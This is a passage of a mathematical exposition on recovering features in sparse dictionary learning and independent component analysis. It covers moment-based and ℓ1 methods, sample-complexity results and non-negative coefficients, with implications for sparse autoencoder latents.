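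Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if only some of the coefficients are Gaussian, an observer can still recover all the features with non-Gaussian coefficients, while those with Gaussian coefficients remain mixed with one another. If only one coefficient is Gaussian, the observer can therefore recover every feature, because there is no other Gaussian coefficient for it to mix with.

### The theorem of independent component analysis

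When the coefficients are independent, only Gaussian coefficients can prevent recovery of the dictionary. Ribot and colleagues credit the main theorem to Comon. It shows that if the dictionary is invertible and the coefficients are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines the dictionary up to the order and scaling of its columns. In the orthonormal model, the columns have unit length, so only their order and signs remain unknown.

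*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that a general square dictionary is identifiable if and only if at most one coefficient is Gaussian. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that, in the identifiable case, any linear transformation that makes the components of the data independent separates the sources.

The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published in the early 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent random variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

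In the orthonormal model, suppose that a rival dictionary FR also has independent coefficients, y = Rᵀs, and that R is not a signed permutation. Some true coefficient sᵢ must contribute to at least two of the rival coefficients, say y₁ and y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that sᵢ is Gaussian. The weights in y₁ and y₂ are two columns of a rotation, so their inner product is zero, and at least one other non-zero term must cancel the term from sᵢ. A second true coefficient therefore contributes to both y₁ and y₂, and it must be Gaussian too. A rival dictionary with independent coefficients can exist only if at least two of the true coefficients are Gaussian.

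De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe the move from uncorrelated to independent components as the step that removes the rotational invariance of PCA. Ribot and colleagues prove that a condition weaker than independence is usually enough, namely that knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of any other. The distribution also matters for non-linear models. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies a class of non-linear mixings in which changing different hidden variables moves the data in perpendicular directions, and finds that the distribution of those variables alone determines which rotations remain possible.

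Exact zeros do help when the data are noisy. Forré considers adding Gaussian noise with an unknown and arbitrary covariance to x. The features remain identifiable if they are linearly independent and no coefficient is the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent remainder. Any coefficient that is exactly zero with positive probability meets the second condition, because a sum with an independent Gaussian part takes each single value, including zero, with probability zero. Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with θ below 1 therefore meet it.

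### Deriving the fourth moment

The theorem guarantees that the distribution of x determines F, but does not specify which statistic to compute. The covariance does not help when the variances are equal, and all third moments are zero when the coefficients are symmetric around zero. The next candidate is the fourth moment.

Take a unit vector u in the span of the features, and let qᵢ = fᵢ · u be its component along feature i, so that Σqᵢ² = 1. The projection of a sample onto u is

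u · x = Σqᵢsᵢ.

Let the coefficients be independent, with mean zero, variance v and fourth moment m = E[sᵢ⁴]. Expanding (Σqᵢsᵢ)⁴ produces products of four coefficients. If a coefficient appears exactly once in a product, the product averages to zero, because that coefficient has mean zero and is independent of the rest. The only products left are sᵢ⁴, with average m, and sᵢ²sⱼ², with average v². The second kind appears six times for each pair of features. Hence

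E[(u · x)⁴] = mΣqᵢ⁴ + 6v²Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢ²qⱼ².

Squaring both sides of Σqᵢ² = 1 gives 2Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢ²qⱼ² = 1 − Σqᵢ⁴, so

E[(u · x)⁴] = 3v² + (m − 3v²)Σqᵢ⁴.

Only the sum Σqᵢ⁴ depends on the direction of u. It equals 1 when u is a feature or the negative of one, and is smaller in every other direction. Its minimum is 1/n, when u has components of equal size along all the features. The features are therefore the directions with the highest fourth moment if m > 3v², and the lowest if m < 3v². If m = 3v², as for a Gaussian variable, the fourth moment is the same in all directions.

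Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients have v = θ and m = 3θ, since the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. The formula becomes

E[(u · x)⁴] = 3θ² + 3θ(1 − θ)Σqᵢ⁴.

Zhai and colleagues derive the same expression, summed over all the columns of a candidate dictionary. The expression is flat only at θ = 1, apart from θ = 0, where there are no data. In the two-dimensional example with θ = 0.1, the fourth moment is 0.30 along either feature, 0.165 halfway between them and about 0.176 along either neuron's axis, while the variance is 0.1 in all of these directions.

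Sparsity is therefore not required, but it makes the features stand out more. The excess kurtosis, (m − 3v²)/v², measures how far the fourth moment departs from that of a Gaussian variable with the same variance. For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients it is 3(1 − θ)/θ, which is 27 at θ = 0.1, 3 at θ = 0.5 and only 0.33 at θ = 0.9. Projecting onto u multiplies the excess kurtosis by Σqᵢ⁴. With 100 features and θ = 0.05, it is 57 along a feature but only 0.57 for a neuron that mixes all the features equally. This fits the central limit theorem, since sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian.

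The fourth moment is convenient, but *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓp-norm Maximization* (Shen, Xue and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, the average of |u · x|^p also singles out the features for any whole number p above 2.

### Dense coefficients and a flat fourth moment

Suppose that every coefficient is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, so that every feature is present in every sample. Then v = m = 1 and

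E[(u · x)⁴] = 3 − 2Σqᵢ⁴.

The features are now the directions with the lowest fourth moment, which is 1 along a feature and rises to 3 − 2/n along a direction that mixes all n features equally. Forré notes that this distribution's excess kurtosis, −2, is the lowest possible. The features are therefore easy to distinguish without any sparsity, provided the observer looks for the lowest fourth moment rather than the highest.

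With two features, looking for sparse coefficients would give the wrong answer here. The samples are then the four corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the features. Along the square's diagonals, the coefficients are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, and exactly one of these is zero in every sample. The diagonals therefore give a sparser description than the true features do. But the diagonal coefficients are not independent, since each is zero exactly when the other is not. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same example, up to scale, to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent.

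Hyvärinen and Oja also illustrate negative and positive kurtosis with simulated data. They mixed two uniformly distributed coefficients, whitened the result, and plotted the kurtosis of its projection onto each direction against that direction's angle. The kurtosis was negative at every angle and lowest at about 1 and 2.6 radians, which were the directions of the two features. They then used the same mixing matrix with two coefficients whose distributions had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The kurtosis was now positive at every angle and highest at the same two angles.

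The {−1, 0, 1} law lies between the sparse and dense cases. Both v and m equal θ, so

E[(u · x)⁴] = 3θ² + θ(1 − 3θ)Σqᵢ⁴.

The fourth moment is highest along the feature directions when θ is below 1/3, and lowest along them when θ is above 1/3. At exactly θ = 1/3, the fourth moment and the variance are both 1/3 in every direction. Forré uses this distribution to show that a variable with zero excess kurtosis doesn't have to be Gaussian. Because the coefficients take only three values, the theorem of independent component analysis still applies, and the features are identifiable. With two features, a scatter plot would show nine points in a tilted square grid whose sides run along the feature directions.

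The sixth moment also reveals them. Repeating the expansion with sixth powers at θ = 1/3 gives

E[(u · x)⁶] = 5/9 − (2/9)Σqᵢ⁶,

which is 1/3 along a feature and 1/2 halfway between two features. Ribot and colleagues make the general point that a statistic of one fixed order can fail even when the coefficients are not Gaussian, so an observer may in principle need statistics of many orders. Higher orders tend to require more data. In the guarantees that Shen and colleagues prove for Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, the number of samples grows with the power.

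The on/off law has a similar weakness at a value of θ close to those experimenters use. Its variance is v = θ(1 − θ) and its fourth central moment is v(1 − 3v), which gives the last row of this table.

| Law | Fourth moment along u | Where it is flat |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli–Gaussian | 3θ² + 3θ(1 − θ)Σqᵢ⁴ | θ = 1 |
| −1 or 1, never zero | 3 − 2Σqᵢ⁴ | nowhere |
| {−1, 0, 1} | 3θ² + θ(1 − 3θ)Σqᵢ⁴ | θ = 1/3 |
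| On/off, mean subtracted | 3v² + v(1 − 6v)Σqᵢ⁴ | θ ≈ 0.21 and θ ≈ 0.79 |

At θ = 0.2, the probability used in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the fourth moment is 0.0832 along a feature and 0.0800 halfway between two features, a difference of only 4%. The third moment distinguishes these directions much better because on/off coefficients are not symmetric around their mean. It equals v(1 − 2θ)Σqᵢ³, which here is 0.096 along a feature and 0.068 halfway between two. It also distinguishes a feature's direction from the opposite direction, where it is negative.

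## Finding the features by looking for sparsity

An observer who expects sparse coefficients can search for the features more directly than through moments. The best candidates are the unit vectors u whose inner products with the samples are most often zero. If u is a feature, the inner products are that feature's coefficients, most of which are zero. If u blends several features, the inner product is non-zero whenever at least one of them is present, so it is zero less often.

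### Counting non-zero projections

As before, let qᵢ = fᵢ · u be the component of u along feature i, so that u · x = Σqᵢsᵢ. If u blends k features and the coefficients are Bernoulli–Gaussian, u · x is non-zero with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. For θ = 0.1 this is 10% for a single feature, 19% for any blend of two features and 65% for any blend of ten.

A blend could look sparse by chance in a small sample. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that this is unlikely once the number of samples p exceeds a constant times n log n, provided that θ is at least 1/n and below a fixed constant. Each row of the coefficient matrix S lists one feature's coefficients across all samples. They showed that, with high probability, every row has at most (10/9)θp non-zero entries, while every combination of two or more rows has more than (11/9)θp. Since F is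 invertible, projecting the data onto a direction gives a combination of the rows of S, so the sparsest projections are the rows themselves. An older argument required k + 1 samples for every possible set of k active features. With 100 features, five of them active at a time, it needs about 450 million samples, whereas n log n is about 460 before multiplying by the constant.

Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, derived conditions that guarantee a unique dictionary without assuming the coefficients are random. They found that order n samples can be enough if a fixed proportion of the coefficients, even as low as 10%, is zero.

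These results show that the sparsest dictionary is the right one, but not how to find it in practice. With two features and θ = 0.1, the share of non-zero projections is 10% at the features and 19% in every other direction, however close to a feature, so a step-by-step search has no gradient to follow. Minimising the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of non-zero entries, is also NP-hard in general, as Zhai and colleagues point out.

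### Replacing the count with an average

The usual substitute is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Divided by the number of samples, it gives the objective

f(u) = (1/p) Σⱼ |u · xⱼ|,

which the observer minimises over unit vectors u. In the standard model, the variance of u · x is θ in every direction. A low average absolute value therefore means that the same variance comes from a few large projections, with the rest close to zero.

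For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, Bai and colleagues calculate the expected value of f exactly. Let Ω be the random set of active features in a sample, and let q_Ω be the list q with every component outside Ω set to zero. Once Ω is fixed, u · x is a sum of independent normal variables with weights qᵢ, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation ‖q_Ω‖. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Averaging over Ω gives

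E|u · x| = √(2/π) · E‖q_Ω‖.

Apart from a constant of about 0.8, the objective is thus the average length of q after a random deletion of its components.

With two features, q is (1, 0) if u is one of them. Its restricted length is then 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so the average is θ. If u is halfway between the features, both components of q are 1/√2. The restricted length is then 1/√2 when exactly one feature is active, which has probability 2θ(1 − θ), and 1 when both are active, which has probability θ². For θ = 0.1, this average is 0.18 × 0.707 + 0.01 = 0.137, compared with 0.1 when u is a feature.

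| θ | At a feature | Halfway between two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.937 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |

The contrast disappears at θ = 1, where the coefficients are Gaussian and no method can find the features. In higher dimensions, the contrast between a feature and an equal blend of all the features is larger. The average length for such a blend is close to √θ when n is large. At θ = 0.1, this is about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a feature.

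### From √n active features to a constant fraction

The set of unit vectors is curved, so minimising f over it is not a convex problem. Spielman and colleagues used a flat constraint instead. They chose a vector r, either a sample or the sum of two samples, and minimised the average of |w · x| over all vectors w with w · r = 1. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The intended solution is w = fⱼ/bⱼ, where b = Fᵀr is the vector of r's unknown coefficients and fⱼ is the feature with the largest coefficient. Solving the program for many choices of r and keeping the sparsest independent results gives all the features.

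They proved that this works with order n² log² n samples if the average number of active features per sample is at most a constant times √n. Just above that limit, the method fails because w can also be a blend of all the active features of r, w = Σ sign(bᵢ)fᵢ/‖b‖₁. The average of |w · x| is then about 1/√n for any θ. For the intended solution it is about 0.8θ/|bⱼ|, where |bⱼ|, the largest coefficient, grows only like √(log n). The blend therefore has the lower value once θ exceeds roughly √(log n/n). Its value is lower because it is a short vector, and short vectors have small projections whether or not those projections are sparse.

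Sun and colleagues returned to the unit sphere, where every candidate has the same length, and proved recovery when a constant fraction of the features is active. With n = 10,000 features, a fraction of 10% allows 1,000 active features, compared with 100 for √n. According to Bai and colleagues, the proof requires about n^5.5 samples and a computationally intensive algorithm that uses second derivatives. The proof also replaces the absolute value with a smooth approximation. Gilboa and colleagues later showed that ordinary gradient descent from a random start has a similar guarantee, and Bai and colleagues removed the smoothing.

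The choice of r in the linear program also matters when neurons mix features. An earlier method by Gottlieb and Neylon took r from the neuron axes. Spielman and colleagues point out that this fails if F is a scaled Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is 1/√n or −1/√n. Each neuron then responds equally strongly to every feature, so no entry of b is larger in magnitude than the others. Taking r from the data samples avoids this problem, because their coefficients don't depend on how the features are oriented relative to the neurons.

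### The minima and saddles

Bai and colleagues show that the expected ℓ1 objective, although non-convex, has no local minima other than the features and their negatives, so there are no others to trap a search. They find every stationary point on the sphere, meaning every point where the slope is zero or, at a kink, where zero is among the possible slopes. These points are the equal blends, in which k components of q are each 1/√k or −1/√k and the rest are zero. When k is 1, the blend is a feature or its negative and is a global minimum. When k is 2 or more, some direction leads downhill. Bai and colleagues call all the blends with k of 2 or more saddles, though a few are maxima, such as the halfway points between two features in two dimensions.

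There are 3ⁿ − 1 equal blends, all of them stationary points. With 10 features, that makes 59,048, of which only 20 are minima. An equal blend of two features among many is a saddle. Tilting it towards a third feature raises the objective, because the projection is then non-zero more often, but shifting the balance towards either of the original two lowers it. A small random error in the balance is therefore enough to move a search away from the saddle.

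Bai and colleagues also divide most of the sphere into regions where one component of q is larger than all the others by a set margin. Within each region, the objective slopes down towards the feature with the largest component, so that component's margin over the others tends to grow. Their main theorem requires the square of the largest component to be at least 1 + 1/(5 log n) times the square of the next largest. For 100 features, the component itself must be only about 2% larger. A random starting direction meets this condition with probability at least one half, and by symmetry each feature is equally likely to have the largest component.

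### Descending to one feature at a time

Bai and colleagues use Riemannian subgradient descent. "Riemannian" here means that the search stays on the sphere, and a subgradient is a substitute for the slope where the absolute value has a kink.

1. Choose a unit vector u at random.
2. Compute v = (1/p) Σⱼ sign(u · xⱼ) xⱼ, the average of the samples after reversing those with a negative projection. Where the projection is zero, any number from −1 to 1 can stand in for the sign.
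3. Subtract from v its component along u, leaving only the part tangent to the sphere.
4. Replace u with u − ηv, where η is the step size, and rescale the result to unit length.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller η, and at the end return the u with the lowest objective.

In the earlier example with f₁ = (0.8, 0.6), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and θ = 0.1, suppose u starts along the first neuron's axis. Its components along the features are q = (0.8, −0.6). With unlimited data, and leaving out the constant √(2/π), the subgradient in these coordinates is (0.098, −0.096). Removing its component along q leaves (−0.011, −0.014). A step of size 5 in the opposite direction, followed by rescaling, changes q to about (0.85, −0.53). This increases the larger component and reduces the smaller one in magnitude, and the average length falls from 0.136 to 0.134. Further steps bring u to f₁.

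The steps have to shrink because the objective has a sharp, V-shaped minimum at each feature. In this example the slope is still about 0.09 right beside the minimum, so a fixed step would keep jumping over it. The same sharpness makes ℓ1 methods precise, since even a small deviation from the feature noticeably raises the objective.

One run finds one feature, and a new random start may lead to the same one again. Finding all n features is like collecting a full set of cards from random packets, and takes about n log n successful runs, or 519 on average for 100 features. The theorem only guarantees that half the starts are good, so the total could be twice that.

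### The guarantee and the simulations

The theorem of Bai and colleagues covers a square orthonormal dictionary with at least three features, independent Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, no noise, and θ between 1/n and 1/2. With high probability, order n log n random starts recover every feature to within a chosen distance ε, up to order and sign, if the number of samples is at least

C n⁴ log³ n / θ²,

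where C is a constant. The running time is polynomial, though accuracy is expensive: halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 6.

The fourth power of n comes from the part of each region where the guaranteed slope towards the feature is smallest, only of order θ/(n^(3/2) log n). The slope computed from the samples has to be accurate to within that amount everywhere on the sphere. An accuracy of t takes about n/t² samples, up to a logarithm, and substituting the guaranteed slope for t gives the bound above.

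In practice, far fewer samples were enough. Bai and colleagues tested dictionaries of 30, 50, 70 and 100 features at θ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with sample sizes from 10n^0.5 to 10n^2.5. They generated 10 datasets for each setting and ran the algorithm about 5n log n times on each, which is 2,303 runs for 100 features. A dataset counted as a success only if the runs found every feature to within 0.001. Recovery succeeded once the number of samples reached the order of n², and larger θ required more samples. For 100 features and θ = 0.1, n⁴/θ² is 10 billion before including the logarithms and the constant, whereas 10n² is 100,000.

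Half of these tests used the neuron axes as the dictionary, and the other half used a random rotation of them. In theory, the algorithm should find mixed features as easily as features that line up with neurons. Rotating the data and the starting point together rotates every later step in the same way, and a random starting direction is as likely after the rotation as before.

Spielman and colleagues had earlier tested linear programs on dictionaries that were not orthonormal, with n = 10 to 60 features and 1 to 10 of them active in each sample. The best version recovered nearly all the dictionaries from only 5n log n samples, except when there were 10 features and at least 6 were active. K-SVD, a widely used method that alternates between estimating the coefficients and the dictionary, sometimes got stuck in a wrong solution, even on fairly sparse data and with five random restarts.

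### Finding all the features at once

Restarts waste effort because separate runs keep finding the same features. Zhai and colleagues instead search for the whole dictionary at once. Let the orthogonal matrix A be the current estimate of Fᵀ, so that AX estimates the coefficients. They maximise ‖AX‖₄⁴, the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of AX. The fourth-moment formula derived earlier implies that this sum is largest on average when the rows of A are the features. Each iteration of their algorithm has three parts.

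1. Matching: compute AX, the projections of the samples onto the current directions.
2. Stretching: cube every entry, which enlarges large projections relative to small ones, then multiply by Xᵀ to obtain the matrix (AX)^∘3 Xᵀ, where ∘3 means entry by entry.
3. Projection: compute the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of this matrix and set the new A to UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

The last part keeps the rows of A perpendicular, so two of them cannot converge on the same feature. The algorithm also has no step size to choose.

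With two features, we can follow the iteration exactly. Suppose that A is rotated by an angle φ from the true answer. If we first consider only the part of the update that depends on sparsity, cubing the entries of a rotation matrix gives cos³φ and sin³φ, so the new angle φ′ satisfies

tan φ′ = tan³φ.

An error of 30° falls to 10.9° after one iteration, 0.41° after two, and 0.00002° after three. At exactly 45°, where each row is an equal blend, the angle doesn't change. But this balance is unstable, so an error of 44° falls to about 0.01° in five iterations.

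Real data add another term to the update. Zhai and colleagues show that, before the projection, the expected update is proportional to (1 − θ)W^∘3 + θW, where W = AF. The term θW pulls the estimate back towards its current position. At θ = 0.1, an error of 30° falls to 13.6°, 2.2° and 0.22° over three iterations. Close to the answer, each iteration reduces the error by a factor of about 1/θ. Subtracting the extra term restores the faster rate, but this requires an estimate of θ.

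Zhai and colleagues prove that the best possible A is close to the true dictionary, up to order and signs, given on the order of θn² log n/ε² samples, where ε controls the average squared error. This holds for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, though the constant grows without limit as θ approaches either end. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than Bai and colleagues give, because it does not show that the iteration will find the best A. For general n, Zhai and colleagues prove convergence only for the idealised update without the extra term, and only from starting points where the squared differences between W and a signed permutation sum to less than 0.579. With 100 features and equal errors, each direction would have to start within about 4.4° of a feature. Shen and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody knew whether the sum of fourth powers has other local maxima over orthogonal matrices.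 They proved convergence from a random start for finding one feature at a time with unlimited data.

The experiments are much more encouraging than the proof. Zhai and colleagues ran the method from 100 random starts with 50 features and 20,000 samples, and from another 100 with 100 features and 40,000 samples, all at θ = 0.3. Every run found the dictionary within 30 iterations. With 50 features and enough data, the method worked up to θ ≈ 0.6, beyond the range of Bai and colleagues' theorem. The number of samples needed again grew roughly as n². The following results are averages of five trials with 100 features, 40,000 samples and θ = 0.3. SPAMS is an established package for sparse dictionary learning.

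| Method | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | 8.34% | 569 |
| SPAMS | 0.02% | 366 |
| ℓ1 subgradient descent | 0.27% | 2,808 |
| Matching, stretching and projection | 0.35% | 7 |

The error is how far ‖AF‖₄⁴/n falls below its maximum of 1. If all features are equally inaccurate, an error of 0.35% corresponds to an angle of about 2.4°, and 0.02% to about 0.6°. The fourth-power method is much faster but less precise, because its objective is nearly flat around a feature. One could use it to find an approximate dictionary and then refine it with an ℓ1 method. The comparison slightly favours subgradient descent, because its stopping rule used the true dictionary.

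The algorithm converges in fewer iterations with higher powers, but in tests with 30 features, Shen and colleagues found that it needed the fewest samples with the third power of the absolute value.

### How many samples are necessary

Simulations suggest that both algorithms need about n² samples, while the counting argument requires only about n log n. Work since 2020 has partly explained this gap.

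*Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) studies independent coefficients with non-zero excess kurtosis, whether or not they are sparse. It proves that, with unlimited computing time, order n/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate the features to within an angle whose sine is ε. Its method for reaching this limit must examine a number of directions that grows exponentially with n. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) had already found that an optimal Bayesian learner needs only a number of samples proportional to the dimension.

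Auddy and Yuan also show that maximising the fourth moment of the samples fails when there are far fewer than n² of them, because the best direction is then almost perpendicular to every feature. In a rough calculation, a sample has squared length about θn under the Bernoulli–Gaussian law. If u points along a single sample, that sample alone contributes about θ²n²/p to the average fourth power, while a true feature gives 3θ. When p is below about θn²/3, a direction that merely fits one sample therefore scores higher than any feature, so a better algorithm for maximising the same quantity would not help.

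More robust estimates of the fourth moment avoid this failure, but fast algorithms have a broader limitation. Auddy and Yuan consider low-degree polynomial algorithms, whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree at most about log n. Many practical methods, including power iteration, fit this description. No such algorithm can reliably estimate the features across the class of distributions they study from fewer than n² samples, up to logarithmic factors. This is evidence that fast methods need n² samples in general, but not a proof, since other kinds of fast algorithm exist. It also leaves open whether fewer samples could be enough for a particular distribution with many exact zeros.

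Much of the difficulty is in finding a good starting point. *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (Liang, Fattahi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a method that begins with an approximate dictionary. It computes the projections, sets the small ones to zero, and then finds the orthogonal matrix that best reproduces the data from the remaining coefficients. Each repetition at least halves the error, and order n/θ² samples are enough. However, the total error of the starting dictionary must be at most of order 1/log n, and θ must be at most 1/144. The non-zero coefficients must also stay above a minimum size, so the result does not cover the Bernoulli–Gaussian distribution.

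*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) also finds that little data is needed to make the true dictionary a sharp local minimum of an ℓ1 objective. For n features, on the order of n log n samples are enough. In simulations with 25 to 70 overlapping features, the true dictionary had a 50% chance of being a sharp local minimum with about 16.5n + 63 samples.

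Auddy and Yuan doubt that random starts are adequate in high dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every feature. They propose a more elaborate starting procedure that provably works with about n² samples. But in experiments by Zhai and colleagues, random starts succeeded every time with 4n² to 8n² samples, so they seem to be enough, at least for dictionaries of 50 or 100 features.

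### Where the proofs use their assumptions

Independence enters at several points. The formula for the expected ℓ1 objective needs the values of the active coefficients to be independent and normal, but it holds for any pattern of co-occurrence. The result that only features are minima does rely on independent activity. Suppose that two features each occur with probability θ, and that both occur together with probability c. The average length is then higher halfway between them than at either feature by

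(√2 − 1)(θ − c).

If the features are independent, c = θ² and the formula gives the earlier difference of 0.037 at θ = 0.1. The difference shrinks as the features occur together more often, and it vanishes when they always occur together. The fourth moment also fails at that point. In this two-feature case, moderate co-occurrence therefore makes the minima shallower but doesn't move them. The estimate of n log n runs also assumes that all features are equally common. Otherwise, far fewer starts could end at some features than at others.

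Noise affects the three objectives differently. Counting non-zero projections fails under any continuous noise, because every projection becomes non-zero. Spielman and colleagues list the need for exact data as a limitation of their method, and Bai and colleagues' theorem also assumes noiseless data. Still, Gaussian noise that is equal in every direction does not move the minima of the expected ℓ1 objective in the two-feature example. If each neuron receives noise of variance 0.09, almost as much as the signal's 0.1, the difference in the objective between a feature and the halfway point falls from 0.037 to 0.017. Such noise raises the fourth moment by the same amount in all directions, so its maxima do not move either. Shen and colleagues prove that the best solution of their objectives recovers the features under this kind of noise, but more samples are needed.

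Most of the proofs also require as many features as dimensions. If there are fewer features, the observer must first restrict the search to their span. Otherwise the sparsest projection is onto a direction perpendicular to all the features, which gives zero for every sample and recovers no feature. If there are more features than dimensions, interference generally prevents a projection from isolating one coefficient, so recovery requires different methods, such as the one in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022), which needs roughly d⁴ samples in its hardest setting.

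## Signed and non-negative coefficients

A feature whose coefficient can take either sign is a line through the origin with two equivalent directions, whereas a non-negative coefficient gives the feature a single direction. Most of the proofs so far use signed coefficients, while most SAEs have non-negative latents. Whether coefficients are signed affects what we can learn about a feature from the data and how many latents an SAE needs to represent it.

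### The undetermined sign

The sign ambiguity of symmetric coefficients does not affect reconstruction, but it can mislead anyone who interprets or edits a network. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained SAEs with signed latents and found one latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Another training run could learn the same latent with its signs reversed, and adding a positive amount of it would then push the model the opposite way. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore pair latents from two runs by absolute cosine similarity and align their signs before comparing activations.

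If signed coefficients are skewed, the observer can choose between f and −f by a rule, such as taking the direction whose coefficients have a positive third moment, and separate runs will agree on the sign. If the coefficients are symmetric, no such rule exists, and the observer needs an input whose content is already known to determine the sign. Non-negative coefficients remove the ambiguity, because only one of f and −f gives coefficients that are never negative.

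### Turning the data into a quadrant

Non-negativity can also reveal the features. In a plot of two non-negative coefficients, all the samples lie in the upper right quadrant. Since F is a rotation, the activation vectors lie in a rotated copy of that quadrant, whose edges point along the two features. To find the features, an observer can rotate the data until no coordinate is negative. If the data reach both edges, only one orientation works, apart from swapping the axes. If the data leave a gap along an edge, slightly different orientations also work.

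*Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2002) proves this for any number of dimensions. Suppose the coefficients sᵢ are non-negative and independent, with variance 1, and that each is well-grounded, meaning that P(sᵢ < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0, so that values arbitrarily close to zero occur. Let y = Qs, where Q is a square orthonormal matrix. Then the entries of y are all non-negative if and only if Q is a permutation matrix.

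If Q has no negative entries, it must be a permutation. Its rows are perpendicular, so no two of them can be non-zero in the same column, and each row can therefore have only one non-zero entry. Any other Q has a negative entry, say the one that multiplies sᵢ in yⱼ. Because the coefficients are independent and well-grounded, some samples have sᵢ clearly above zero and all the others almost zero, which makes yⱼ negative.

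Sparse coefficients are well-grounded because they are often exactly zero, but Plumbley's theorem doesn't require sparsity. A coefficient spread uniformly between 0 and 1 is well-grounded even if it is nonzero in every sample, while one spread between 1 and 2 is not. Non-negative coefficients cannot be Gaussian, so the theorem of independent component analysis already guarantees that the features are identifiable in both cases. Plumbley's theorem adds a simpler test that uses only signs and doesn't require measuring independence.

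Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, turn the test into a cost that a computer can minimise,

J(W) = Σᵢ E[min(0, yᵢ)²], with y = Wx,

and prove that gradient search over orthogonal matrices W finds the features. For two on/off features and an estimate rotated by an angle φ of up to 45°, the cost is θ(1 − θ) sin²φ. It never decreases between there and 180°, so the search has no false minimum to fall into. At θ = 0.2, where the fourth moment barely separates a feature from the halfway point, J is 0 at the features and 0.08 halfway.

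Independence matters here because it guarantees that each feature sometimes occurs almost alone. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of what can go wrong without it. In one version, the coefficient lists are the six orderings of (1, ½, 0). Every coefficient is sometimes zero, so the data touch all three faces of the positive octant, but no feature ever occurs alone. A half-turn about the line s₁ = s₂ = s₃ sends (1, ½, 0) to (0, ½, 1) and only rearranges the six lists. The rotated dictionary therefore fits the data with non-negative coefficients that are just as sparse.

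If each feature sometimes occurs alone, correlations between coefficients don't prevent recovery, provided the observer knows the features are perpendicular and skips whitening. Noise is a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes exact data and noise pushes some true coefficients below zero.

### The mean of non-negative coefficients

Non-negative coefficients have a positive mean, so the activation vectors have a nonzero mean. Many recovery methods begin by subtracting this mean, but that would make the quadrant test fail. The corner of the quadrant would no longer be at the origin, and even a feature's true coefficient would be negative whenever the feature was absent. An observer who needs to whiten the data should compute the covariance around the mean but apply the whitening matrix to the original samples. *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*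 does this in a fast algorithm that provably finds all n features in at most n(n − 1)/2 iterations, or 4,950 for 100 features.

The mean also interferes with the ℓ1 method of the previous section. With on/off coefficients, the average absolute projection is θ along a feature and √2θ(1 − θ) along the blend (f₁ − f₂)/√2, where the two means cancel. Above θ ≈ 0.29 the blend's value is lower, so the method selects a blend instead of a feature. Subtracting the mean makes this happen at every θ, because the average along a feature becomes 2θ(1 − θ) while the blend's stays the same. The method relies on absent features having coefficients of exactly 0, and centring changes these to −θ.

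One remedy is to subtract randomly chosen samples from one another. If x and x′ are independent samples, then x − x′ = F(s − s′), so the features are unchanged and the new coefficients are symmetric about zero. On/off coefficients with θ = 0.1 become −1, 0 or 1, and are non-zero 18% of the time. The ℓ1 method finds the features up to sign, and the correct signs are those that make the original coefficients non-negative.

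An SAE handles the mean through its offset b_dec. For non-negative features, the right offset is the corner of the quadrant, which here is the origin. If b_dec were at the mean, an absent on/off feature would need a coefficient of −θ, but a ReLU latent cannot be negative.

### Why a ReLU latent has only one sign

A ReLU latent can add its decoder direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A signed coefficient therefore takes two latents:

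sf = ReLU(s)f + ReLU(−s)(−f).

The two latents for a signed feature have opposite encoder and decoder directions, and at most one is active for any input. The L0 is the same as with one signed latent, but the SAE has to be twice as wide. If an SAE has only n latents for n symmetric features, and each latent represents one sign of a different feature, the SAE reconstructs only half the variance. Every latent would still have a cosine similarity of 1 with a true feature, so the usual recovery score would not show the loss.

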